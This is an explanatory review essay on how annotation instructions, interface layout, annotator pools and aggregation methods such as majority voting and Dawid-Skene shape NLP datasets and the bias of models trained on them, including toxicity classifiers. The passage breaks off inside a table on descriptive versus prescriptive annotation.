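Quoref tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a passage is referring to. People can ask about this in many ways, but four of the eleven examples in the annotators' instructions asked for a name, as did well over half of the collected questions. The pattern was therefore more common in the annotators' questions than in the examples they were given. The same happened in four other benchmarks, at least in their training data.

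A pattern could also be common because it is the natural way to ask the question. Parmar and colleagues think this is unlikely, since a question about duration could equally begin "For how much time" or "What is the duration of". They also compare QASC and HotpotQA, two benchmarks that require combining several facts. The dominant pattern differs between the two, and in each case it matches the benchmark's own instructions.

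This argument is convincing for Quoref but not for every benchmark. In MultiRC, the "dominant" pattern occurs in only one of seven examples, so annotators could hardly have learned it there. The pattern, "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", is a common way to start an English question and is also dominant in three other benchmarks. The 60.5% average therefore includes many questions that people would have written anyway. However, Parmar and colleagues consider their figures an underestimate, because they counted only one pattern per benchmark and missed most paraphrases.

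A small experiment avoids most of these difficulties. Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions from the instructions for MC-TACO and Quoref, with and without the examples.

| Task | Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event duration (MC-TACO) | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| Reference (Quoref) | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

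Without examples, the students also used more distinct patterns, ten instead of four for duration and nine instead of five for reference. Ten graduate students don't represent a crowd of paid workers well, but the differences are large, and the researchers changed only the examples. "How long" was already a popular way to ask about duration without examples, at 38%, so the examples exaggerated an existing preference. For Quoref, the examples seem to have created most of the pattern.

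### What models learn from the copied patterns

To measure the effect on models, Parmar and colleagues divided seven of the benchmarks into items with and without the dominant pattern. They trained two sizes of T5, a Google language model, first on the pattern items alone and then on all items. Scores are F1, from 0 to 100, and the gap is relative to the score on pattern items.

| Training data | Model size | Score on pattern items | Score on other items | Gap |
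|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern items only | Base | 55.9 | 42.2 | 24.5% |
| Pattern items only | Large | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8.3% |
| All items | Base | 56.4 | 52.4 | 7.1% |
| All items | Large | 54.8 | 53.4 | 2.6% |

In the table, base models trained on all the items scored about ten points higher on items without the pattern than those trained only on pattern items, but almost no higher on pattern items. The test items were the same in both cases, so harder questions can't explain the difference. The models trained only on pattern items had failed to learn things that the missing items would have taught them.

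However, the averages make the base models look worse than they were, because they include DROP, for which the researchers used a specialised model instead of T5 and tested only one size. When trained only on DROP's "how many" questions, that model scored 75.7 on pattern items and 31.8 on the rest. Without DROP, the base models' gap after training on pattern items alone is about 16%, still twice that of the large models. After training on everything, it is about 10%.

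Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to instruction bias. That holds for T5, but less so for BART, the other model family they tested. After pattern-only training, the gap was 27.9% for the smaller BART and 22.2% for the larger one. After training on all the examples, it was about 10% for both. Even the larger T5 has only 770 million parameters, so we can infer little from these results about the size of the gap in current models.

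### Changing the screen or the definition

Task design also affects annotators who only judge material. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five screen layouts and gave everyone the same definitions and examples. Each tweet received three labels for each question in every layout.

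| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

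Annotators who saw both questions on one screen applied both labels least often. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or thought harder about the difference between the two categories. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice gave fewer labels of whichever kind came second, possibly because they were tired. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT models on each layout's labels. The models disagreed about the same test tweets, most often when one of them was trained on the single-screen labels for offensive language. Any two groups of annotators would disagree somewhat, and the study can't show how much because no two groups used the same layout. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. So the layout changed the labels and the resulting models, but did not inflate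 test scores as a copied phrase can.

Changing the definition can have a larger effect. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for several kinds of bias, and varied the definitions. Ratings of linguistic bias averaged 3.77 out of 6 when the definition covered word choice, 3.40 when it covered grammar that obscured who did what, and 2.97 when it covered demeaning labels. The raters' political orientation and attitudes to gender shifted the averages by less than 0.1 points.

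That comparison seems to favour the instructions view, but it covers only a few of the raters' traits. The definition accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias and around 1% or less for the other three kinds. People who had read the same definition still often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A definition can therefore shift a dataset's average rating while leaving most of the differences between individual raters.

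### Why new annotators don't expose the problem

If the annotators for an annotator-disjoint test set read the same instructions as the training annotators, they will tend to copy the same phrases and use the same strategies, so a model that learned these as shortcuts will keep its advantage.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a random split, 77% on an annotator-disjoint split and 65% on questions by new people who read different instructions. The 3-point drop is due to personal habits and the further 12-point drop is due to the instructions, assuming the new questions are equally difficult. Researchers who ran only the first two tests would conclude that the problem was minor. Real effects may not separate so neatly, but a test can't reveal the influence of something that is the same in the training and test data.

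Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tried something close to this with language models as the new writers. They gave SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had them write hypotheses for SNLI's premises. A BERT classifier trained only on the human hypotheses scored 72% on human test hypotheses and 88% on GPT-4's, without seeing the premises in either case. The clues it had learned from people's hypotheses therefore worked even better on those from GPT-4, which had contributed nothing to the original dataset.

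Some of the clues to the label came from the instructions. In Llama's text, "Someone" and "catch" were strong signs of a neutral hypothesis, and both words appear in the neutral example it was given. But each model's text also had its own patterns. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and Mistral relied just as heavily on "sitting on a bench". For every test set, the most accurate classifier was the one trained on text by the same writer.

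The language models may have been trained on SNLI, although their hypotheses shared few words with the human ones. They also wrote each set of hypotheses separately, so they could not follow SNLI's advice against reusing sentences, which probably increased the repetition. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt, so their study shows that the patterns also appear when language models write the hypotheses, but not how much the patterns depend on the instructions.

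### Crossing annotators with instructions

To find out how much each cause contributes, a study has to vary both. Let s(a, i) be how often annotator a uses a certain phrase after reading instructions i. It can be broken down as

s(a, i) = m + p(a) + q(i) + r(a, i)

where m is the average over everyone, p(a) is the annotator's personal tendency, q(i) is the effect of the instructions on everyone, and r(a, i) is any extra effect of those instructions on that annotator. If a dataset has only one set of instructions, q(i) is the same for every item, and nobody can tell it apart from m.

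In a hypothetical case, two writers work from two versions of the instructions, one with "How long" in its examples and one without. Ana uses the phrase in 80% of her questions with those examples and 50% without them, while Ben uses it in 60% and 30%. The examples add 30 percentage points for both writers, and Ana is 20 points above Ben with either version, so the writer and the instructions both affect the result, and neither effect depends on the other. If Ben instead stayed at 30% with either version, the examples would increase use of the phrase only among writers inclined to copy it. There would then be no clear answer to whether the annotators or the instructions were to blame.

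A full study would also train models on some combinations of writers and instructions, then test them on new writers, new instructions, and both together. Because writers can't forget examples they have read, the study would need to either present the versions of the instructions in a suitable order or randomly assign them to large groups of writers.

For *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,013 people in four groups, divided by gender and by liberal or conservative politics. They gave each person one of four guidelines for deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. Each of 600 sentences about cloning or the minimum wage received a label for every one of the 16 combinations of group and guideline.

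The groups did not differ significantly in how often they found arguments under the least demanding guideline, which asked only for sentences resembling an opinionated claim. They did differ by both politics and gender under the other three, where conservative men labelled more sentences as arguments than the other groups. So the guideline partly determined whether the annotators' backgrounds mattered, which is the r(a, i) term in the formula. People using the first guideline still often chose different sentences, despite the similar rates.

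Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also tested a BERT model trained on an existing argument dataset. Its F1 score ranged from 0.58 to 0.72 across the 16 sets of labels, but varied by at most 0.04 between groups using the same guideline. The guideline therefore affected the score more than the group did, partly because the model did best with the guideline closest to the one used for its training data. Group averages can hide large differences between individuals, so these results don't rule out strong personal labelling habits.

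### Remedies

Parmar and colleagues recommend giving annotators many varied examples and changing them as the project goes on. A project could show each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of diverse questions, or use a language model to rephrase the examples, so that no single phrase reaches everyone. The variety of examples matters more than the number, since four of the five benchmarks whose annotators overused the pattern had ten or more examples in their instructions.

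They also advise counting patterns during data collection and checking whether a model's score depends on them. Poliak and colleagues similarly recommend comparing new inference models with a version given only the hypothesis. Researchers still use that check, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a hypothesis-only model as part of an attempt to reduce artefacts.

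Repairing the data afterwards is harder. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes evidence for the other two labels, which is a new artefact. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such features across labels instead, and encouraging writers to use a wider range of strategies.

Explicit instructions about style may help too. The designers of COPA, a test of cause and effect, told writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier scored 53.2% on it, close to chance, although COPA's small size may be part of the reason.

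For judging tasks, Kern and colleagues suggest using several screen layouts, since none of their five was clearly best. Wessel and colleagues' ratings show, however, that changing what a definition covers can change what people are measuring, so a project that rotated its definitions would mix several tasks under one label. A project can safely vary the examples and the layout only after settling what the label means.

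## The view that a small, well-trained pool is good enough

Seven labellers can agree on what a label means more easily than seven hundred can. A researcher can meet a small group every week, discuss the items they disagreed on and correct misunderstandings before they affect much of the dataset. For difficult judgements, supporters of small pools think this matters more than variety. They would rather have a few people who know the task, apply consistent standards and work honestly than a crowd of strangers. OpenAI took a similar approach when it hand-picked labellers for its early chat models.

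### What training and feedback achieve

Training seems to make annotators more consistent. Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement rates from 96 studies in which people labelled word meanings or transcribed speech. Trained annotators agreed on 81% of items on average, and untrained ones on 70%. Agreement was 86% after intensive training, which usually meant two days or more, but only 75% after lighter training. Experts and novices both averaged 81%, though the novices were mostly students of the subject. The studies differed in many other ways, and only 11 explicitly reported using untrained annotators, so these gaps are a rough estimate of the effect of training.

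Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, gave their raters much more than one training session. They wanted labels for qualities that help or harm conversations between people who disagree, such as curiosity and moral outrage. They hired seven people through a staffing agency, after interviewing them and asking them to explain their labels aloud. The raters had three 90-minute training sessions and two and a half hours of practice, and the researchers rewrote the definitions in response to the raters' questions. The raters then worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, met weekly to discuss difficult comments, and labelled 11,973 comments from news sites.

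The table compares their agreement with that of crowdworkers on an earlier project, who worked from a template and received no feedback. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts agreement for chance.

| Quality | Earlier crowd | Seven trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 0.314 | 0.435 |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

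The average gain of 0.248 is large, but it isn't clear how much of it came from working closely with the raters. The two groups labelled different data, and alpha depends on the data. When a week's comments were mostly toxic, for example, the seven raters agreed less about compassion and reasoning, because there was little of either to find. Better definitions probably helped too. In pilot studies with ordinary crowdworkers, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities before the researchers refined the definitions, and from 0.12 to 0.43 afterwards.

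Expert feedback reduces some labelling errors more than others. In *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), an expert supervised two commercial teams that labelled memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear. Two people labelled each meme and then agreed on final labels with a third. Every week the expert checked about 100 memes and went through the mistakes with the team. The larger team made significantly fewer errors from the third week on. Wrong labels tended to come in bursts when annotators misunderstood a particular technique. They fell quickly once the expert had explained it. Missed techniques were more common (1,102 cases, against 706 wrong labels), and feedback reduced them much less. Since no team worked without feedback, practice alone may account for some of the improvement.

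### Annotators change as they work

A project that keeps the same people for weeks also gives them time to learn. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) measured this learning in 25 annotators who looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues written by AI. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

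The second time, the annotators were more confident and took 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6. The experts also described more of the likely consequences of giving in to the influence, 3.3 per dialogue instead of 2.3, while the non-experts' average hardly changed. But overall agreement on the techniques only rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which could be due to chance. On average, the annotators kept 65% of their original technique labels.

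Markiewicz and colleagues tested whether the later labels were better by using each set to teach language models the task. With 30 examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the test labels. The gain is small, and it is hard to interpret because the same annotators produced the test labels between the two rounds, and had attended a question-and-answer session just after the first. The later labels may therefore have matched the test labels better because the annotators had settled into a routine, whether or not that routine was more accurate.

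Annotators who stay in a small pool can get better at the work, especially if they already know the subject. But if a third of an annotator's labels change within a month, the start and end of a dataset may follow different rules, and a small pool has few other annotators to balance out the change.

### Costs and careless workers

Training is cheaper for a small pool because each rater has to be paid for the time it takes. The seven hours of training that Schmer-Galunder's raters received would cost $105 per person at their starting wage of $15 an hour. That comes to $735 for seven people and $31,500 for 300, before paying the trainer, who would have to teach 75 groups of four instead of just two groups. A small pool also makes it practical to interview candidates and check their work, which should keep out people who click at random or ignore the instructions, as many of Zhang's candidates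 apparently did.

Many untrained workers can produce good labels for less money than a few trained ones. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) compared two ways of labelling which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence. Most sentences got a single label from one of 17 trained students, at about $0.70 per finished label. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a pool of 228 untrained workers gave each sentence 20 to 25 labels, which the researchers combined statistically, at $0.33 per finished label. The researchers found no evidence that a single label from a student was more informative than one from a crowdworker. They had recruited experienced crowdworkers with approval ratings of at least 98%, and still blocked five of them for poor work.

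### Each label as the truth plus an error

The statistical case for a small pool assumes that every item has a true answer and that annotators report it with some error. If the label is a score, the score that annotator j gives to item i is

yᵢⱼ = tᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where tᵢ is the true score, bⱼ is the annotator's constant bias, such as a tendency to mark low, and eᵢⱼ is a random slip. Averaging several annotators' scores reduces the slips, and also reduces the biases if some people are too high and others too low.

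For yes-or-no labels, the usual equivalent of an average is a majority vote. If three annotators are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Three people who are each right 80% of the time produce a majority label that is right 89.6% of the time, and five produce one that is right 94.2% of the time. On this theory, a project needs only a few competent people. But voting lowers accuracy if each person is right less than half the time. Three people who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority label that is right only 35% of the time.

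The same reasoning suggests that several cheap labels could replace one from an expert. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), an early crowdsourcing study, tested this on five language tasks. In one, Mechanical Turk workers rated the emotions in 100 news headlines. On average, it took four workers to match the experts' ratings as well as another expert did, but the number varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, nine were needed for surprise, and ten were not enough for fear. All 21,690 labels in the study cost $25.82.

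One of the results counts against small pools. Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the ratings of headlines. For five of the seven scales, it did better when it learned from one crowdworker's rating per headline than from one expert's. They suggest that the expert's bias affected the entire training set, whereas the crowd's ratings came from several people whose biases partly cancelled out. They didn't test this explanation, and neither version of the program predicted the ratings well.

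### Weighting annotators by their errors

A majority vote treats all labellers as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that instead estimates how often each person makes each kind of mistake and uses those estimates to infer the true answers. They developed it for medical records, where doctors may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows which is right.

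Each annotator j has a confusion matrix θⱼ. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the annotator gives label l when the truth is k. If πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, the probability that item i belongs to category k is proportional to

πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

This is the share of items in category k multiplied by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if k were the true category.

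Suppose Rosa is right 90% of the time, Sam and Tom are each right 60% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. Rosa says "yes" and the other two say "no". If the truth is "yes", Rosa is right and the others are both wrong, so the two products are

yes: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

no: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability of "yes" is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8, although the majority said "no". When annotators are equally accurate on both answers, this works like a vote where each person's weight is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. Rosa's weight is 2.20 and Sam's and Tom's are 0.41 each, so they can't outvote her even together. Across many such items, a majority vote would be right 79% of the time, which is worse than using Rosa's labels alone.

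In practice nobody knows these accuracies in advance, so Dawid and Skene's method estimates them. It usually starts by provisionally treating the majority vote as the truth and counting how often each annotator departs from it. It then uses those error rates to calculate new probabilities for the true labels, uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The table shows what happens with a large number of items labelled by Rosa, Sam and Tom, if their errors are independent.

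| Round | Estimated accuracy, Rosa | Estimated accuracy, Sam and Tom | Probability of "yes" when only Rosa says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

At first, Sam and Tom look more reliable than they are because their own votes help decide the majority. But each agrees with Rosa more often than with the other, so the procedure gradually identifies her as the reliable one. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

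Unlike a single accuracy figure, the confusion matrix can also correct for an annotator's personal threshold. Suppose a strict annotator marks 95% of abusive comments as abusive, but also 40% of acceptable ones. If half the comments are abusive, this annotator's "abusive" labels are right only 70% of the time, while the "acceptable" labels are right 92% of the time and should count for much more. Someone who answers at random, or always gives the same label, has no effect on the result, because their answers are equally likely whatever the truth is. The method can therefore handle some careless and fraudulent workers without anyone having to identify them.

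### Text with one author

Aggregating annotators' answers doesn't help with writing tasks, because there is only one version of each text. Five people can vote on whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, and this can make the label more reliable, but it doesn't remove the writer's habit of using "nobody" in contradictions.

Careful selection and feedback could still improve the writing. If people take shortcuts because they are in a hurry, as Malaviya and colleagues argue, paying a few writers by the hour and reviewing their questions together should reduce the worst of these shortcuts. The writers would still have their own vocabulary and favourite topics, and with fewer writers, each person's style would make up more of the dataset.

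Dawid and Skene's method can't estimate how two people's errors differ if they never label the same item. Many judging projects have this problem because they save money by collecting only one label for most items.

### Errors the whole pool shares

More labels from the same pool can't correct an error that everyone in it shares. Dawid and Skene's model doesn't solve this, because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of each other, given the true label.

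Training can break that assumption. Suppose Sam and Tom now attend the same training and learn the same rule, so that they always give the same label, but are still right only 60% of the time. Rosa agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the items. The model fits these labels best when it treats Sam and Tom as perfect and Rosa as right 58% of the time. The final labels would then be 60% accurate, even though Rosa's alone are 90% accurate.

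People can also share a bias without any training. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) studied Wikipedia comments, each rated by about ten people. On comments rated by both native and non-native speakers of English, native speakers chose "toxic" 16.9% of the time and non-native speakers 11.8%. Annotators over 30 also used the label more than younger ones.

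Majority voting can widen such a gap between groups. Suppose 70% of native speakers and 40% of non-native speakers would call a comment toxic. A majority of three native speakers would call it toxic 78% of the time, against 35% for three non-native speakers, so the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 43. With more votes from each group, the native speakers' label would settle on toxic and the non-native speakers' label on not toxic, and both labels would look certain.

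Small pools are especially prone to shared blind spots because their members often come from one place. All seven of Schmer-Galunder's raters lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. Many of the comments they rated were about politics, and six of them described themselves as liberal, while the seventh preferred not to say. One rater admitted that it was hard to stay unbiased about the far right, and another had struggled with comments on Canadian politics and Catholic teaching. The raters' weekly discussions could correct many misreadings, but the group had no self-described conservative to point out one that a liberal might miss.

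### Agreement as a measure of quality

Supporters of small pools often use agreement as evidence that the labels are good. Chance-adjusted measures such as alpha have the general form

(A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is how often annotators agree and C is how often they would agree by chance. The true label does not appear in the formula. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly.

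Accurate annotators can also have a low agreement score. Suppose 95% of comments are acceptable, and two people each judge 90% of the acceptable comments and 90% of the unacceptable ones correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of the comments, but they would agree on about 76% by chance because nearly everything is acceptable, so their score after correcting for chance is 0.25. Replacing them with two people who shared a misunderstanding would raise agreement but make the labels less accurate.

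In weeks when Bassi's annotators agreed more with one another, their labels did not match the expert's significantly better. This result comes from about a dozen weekly sessions, too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and it treats one expert as the standard. Discussion after the independent labelling did help. Chance-adjusted agreement with the expert was between 0.13 and 0.38 for individual annotators, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the labels they settled on together.

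Bayerl and Paul found that studies with more annotators generally reported lower agreement, and they warn that a small group may not show the full range of possible disagreement. They recommend at least five annotators when quality is critical. High agreement among three annotators may mean that the task is clear, or that the project missed people who would have read the items differently.

When annotators agree more after training, they may have understood the task better or simply adopted the trainer's opinions. For word meanings or the names of diseases, a project can investigate this by comparing their labels with those of qualified people who had no part in the training. This is much harder for a question such as whether a comment is respectful, because outside judges have their own opinions and there may be no single true answer.

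## The view that annotators' differences are information

Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method assume that every item has one true label. Supporters of perspectivism reject this for many tasks. They argue that people often disagree because they read an item differently or hold different values, and that a dataset should keep those differences. On this view, taking a single label from a small pool presents the outlook of a few people as a fact about the text.

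Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early case for this view using medical sentences in which annotators identified the relation between two marked terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents with a disease that appeared in kidney patients who received them. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". The task's definitions separated the two relations, but most experts couldn't tell from the sentence which one applied. Another sentence described fighting typhus with DDT while antibiotics were scarce, and annotators split over whether it meant that antibiotics treat typhus. They all agreed on a third sentence, which called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Labelling both typhus sentences "treats" hides the fact that one is clear and the other vague.

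*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that somebody must be wrong. She still treats slips of attention as errors. She urges dataset builders to publish every annotator's labels as well as the combined label. Some perspectivists also want the model's output to include several perspectives. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) calls this the strong form of perspectivism and distinguishes it from a weak form, which considers several perspectives only during annotation.

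Perspectivists also object to small pools, because a few annotators may not cover the range of opinion. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) gives this as one of two reasons why datasets rarely record disagreement; the other is that a majority vote hides it. Geva and colleagues treat a strict annotator's threshold as a bias that a model might learn, but to a perspectivist it may be a legitimate opinion about where the line should be. The argument applies much less to tasks where annotators write text, because a favourite phrase doesn't express an opinion.

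### Sentences with more than one reading

If disagreement is only noise, people's ratings of an item should cluster around one value, and averaging them should recover it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on natural language inference in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people on Mechanical Turk, who rated it on a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false, given the first) to 50 (definitely true). After the researchers removed workers whose ratings rarely matched anyone else's and adjusted for differences in how people used the slider, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

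For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve. The other could combine several, as in

p(x) = w N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + (1 − w) N(x; μ₂, σ₂²)

where N is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and w is the share of ratings that belong to the first curve. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings it had not seen. If half the raters are near 40 and half near 0, a single curve will centre on 20, a rating that almost nobody gave.

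For about 20% of the pairs, the best model had a second curve with a weight above 0.2. These second curves also helped to predict the ratings of people outside the fitted sample, so they weren't due to chance in who was sampled. In one pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether something a person confesses must be true.

In a separate experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they compared two words, 0.41 when they saw the words in sentences, and 0.56 when they also saw a full paragraph. For example, people mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking", but disagreed more after reading about boating on a particular canal. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the extra variance.

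These results support perspectivism for a minority of items. Ratings for most pairs had a single peak, so one label or average would describe them reasonably well. The 20% figure may be somewhat high, because two curves can fit a single lopsided group better than one symmetrical curve can. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions light to capture how people ordinarily draw inferences. They acknowledge that strict rules could remove some of the disagreement but would make the task less natural.

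### Who finds a comment toxic

Disagreement about offensive language depends partly on what the raters believe. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though not limited to them), and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes. The table shows how these characteristics correlated with their ratings. A positive number means that people with more of the characteristic gave higher ratings.

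| Rater's characteristic | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English posts, rated racist | Vulgar posts, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | none found |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | none found | none found |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | none found | 0.25 |

The correlations for anti-Black posts are large. Squaring −0.57 gives about 0.33, so differences in racist beliefs account for roughly a third of the variation in people's average racism ratings for these posts. The correlations for African American English are much smaller, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. But in a second study of 173 people rating 571 posts, conservative raters again gave posts in the dialect higher scores, this time for both racism and offensiveness.

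The raters' race mattered less than Sap and colleagues expected. Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' ratings of posts in African American English did not differ significantly. Only 13% of the 641 raters were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, a project that balanced its annotators by race alone might recruit people who mostly shared the same beliefs.

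Liu and colleagues also found that women labelled 16.4% of the Wikipedia comments toxic and men 12.1%. For aggression, the gap between native and non-native English speakers was wider than for toxicity, at 23.2% against 16.1%. Less educated annotators also used the labels more often, but education had no significant effect on accuracy in an analysis that also included gender, age and language.

To measure that accuracy, Liu and colleagues treated the majority vote as the truth and calculated how often each annotator matched it on toxic and on acceptable comments. A perspectivist would object that this makes accuracy depend on which group is larger. If seven native speakers call a comment toxic and three non-native speakers don't, the non-native speakers are counted as wrong, but with seven non-native speakers and three native speakers, the native speakers would be. Liu and colleagues describe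 the group differences as a bias to correct when estimating the true label, while Sap and colleagues take similar differences as a reason to doubt that toxicity has a true label.

Group averages also seem to be a poor guide to how an individual annotator labels. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed several datasets of harmful language with a model that gave every annotator a personal baseline. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no characteristic such as age or gender had a clear effect alone, but some had an effect in combination with the text. In one dataset, the number of hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Their method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so weak group tendencies could still exist.

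### What happens when these labels train a filter

Platforms use classifiers to find posts they may want to hide or remove. If annotators misjudge a dialect, a classifier trained on their labels can learn to do the same. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied this in two widely used collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.36 with "abusive" in the larger one.

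They then trained a classifier on each collection and looked at its false positives, meaning tweets the classifier put in a toxic category when the annotators had not.

| Training data | False label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Out of 1,000 tweets in each dialect that the annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier would therefore flag 463 in African American English and 90 in white-aligned English. These flags contradict the annotators' own labels, so the classifier linked dialect to offensiveness more strongly than the annotators did.

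The usual test score doesn't reveal this problem, because any prejudice the annotators had is also in the test labels, and a classifier that reproduces it is marked correct. The same classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive and it could score well by doing the same.

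The gap was smaller on ordinary tweets from another source. The classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, compared their predictions for the two dialects, and found evidence of racial bias in all five datasets.

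A commercial system had similar faults. Perspective, Alphabet's toxicity detector, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of African American English use the first as a harmless equivalent of the second. A filter with this fault would disproportionately silence Black users, a group it is partly meant to protect, and could also miss attacks on them. In the study of raters' beliefs, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low, a difference just short of statistical significance.

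A second experiment in the 2019 study suggests that annotators gave some of the original labels because they lacked information. The researchers asked new workers whether tweets could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% among workers who were told the dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some of these workers may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if some workers who weren't given these prompts misunderstood the tweets, their "yes" answers were mistakes, and keeping them in a dataset as a perspective would preserve the harm too.

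### Recording opinions or applying a policy

Whether a project should keep disagreement depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own judgements, like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how people understand hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its rules needs prescriptive ones.

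To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three sets of instructions. Kappa, like alpha, measures agreement, adjusted for chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
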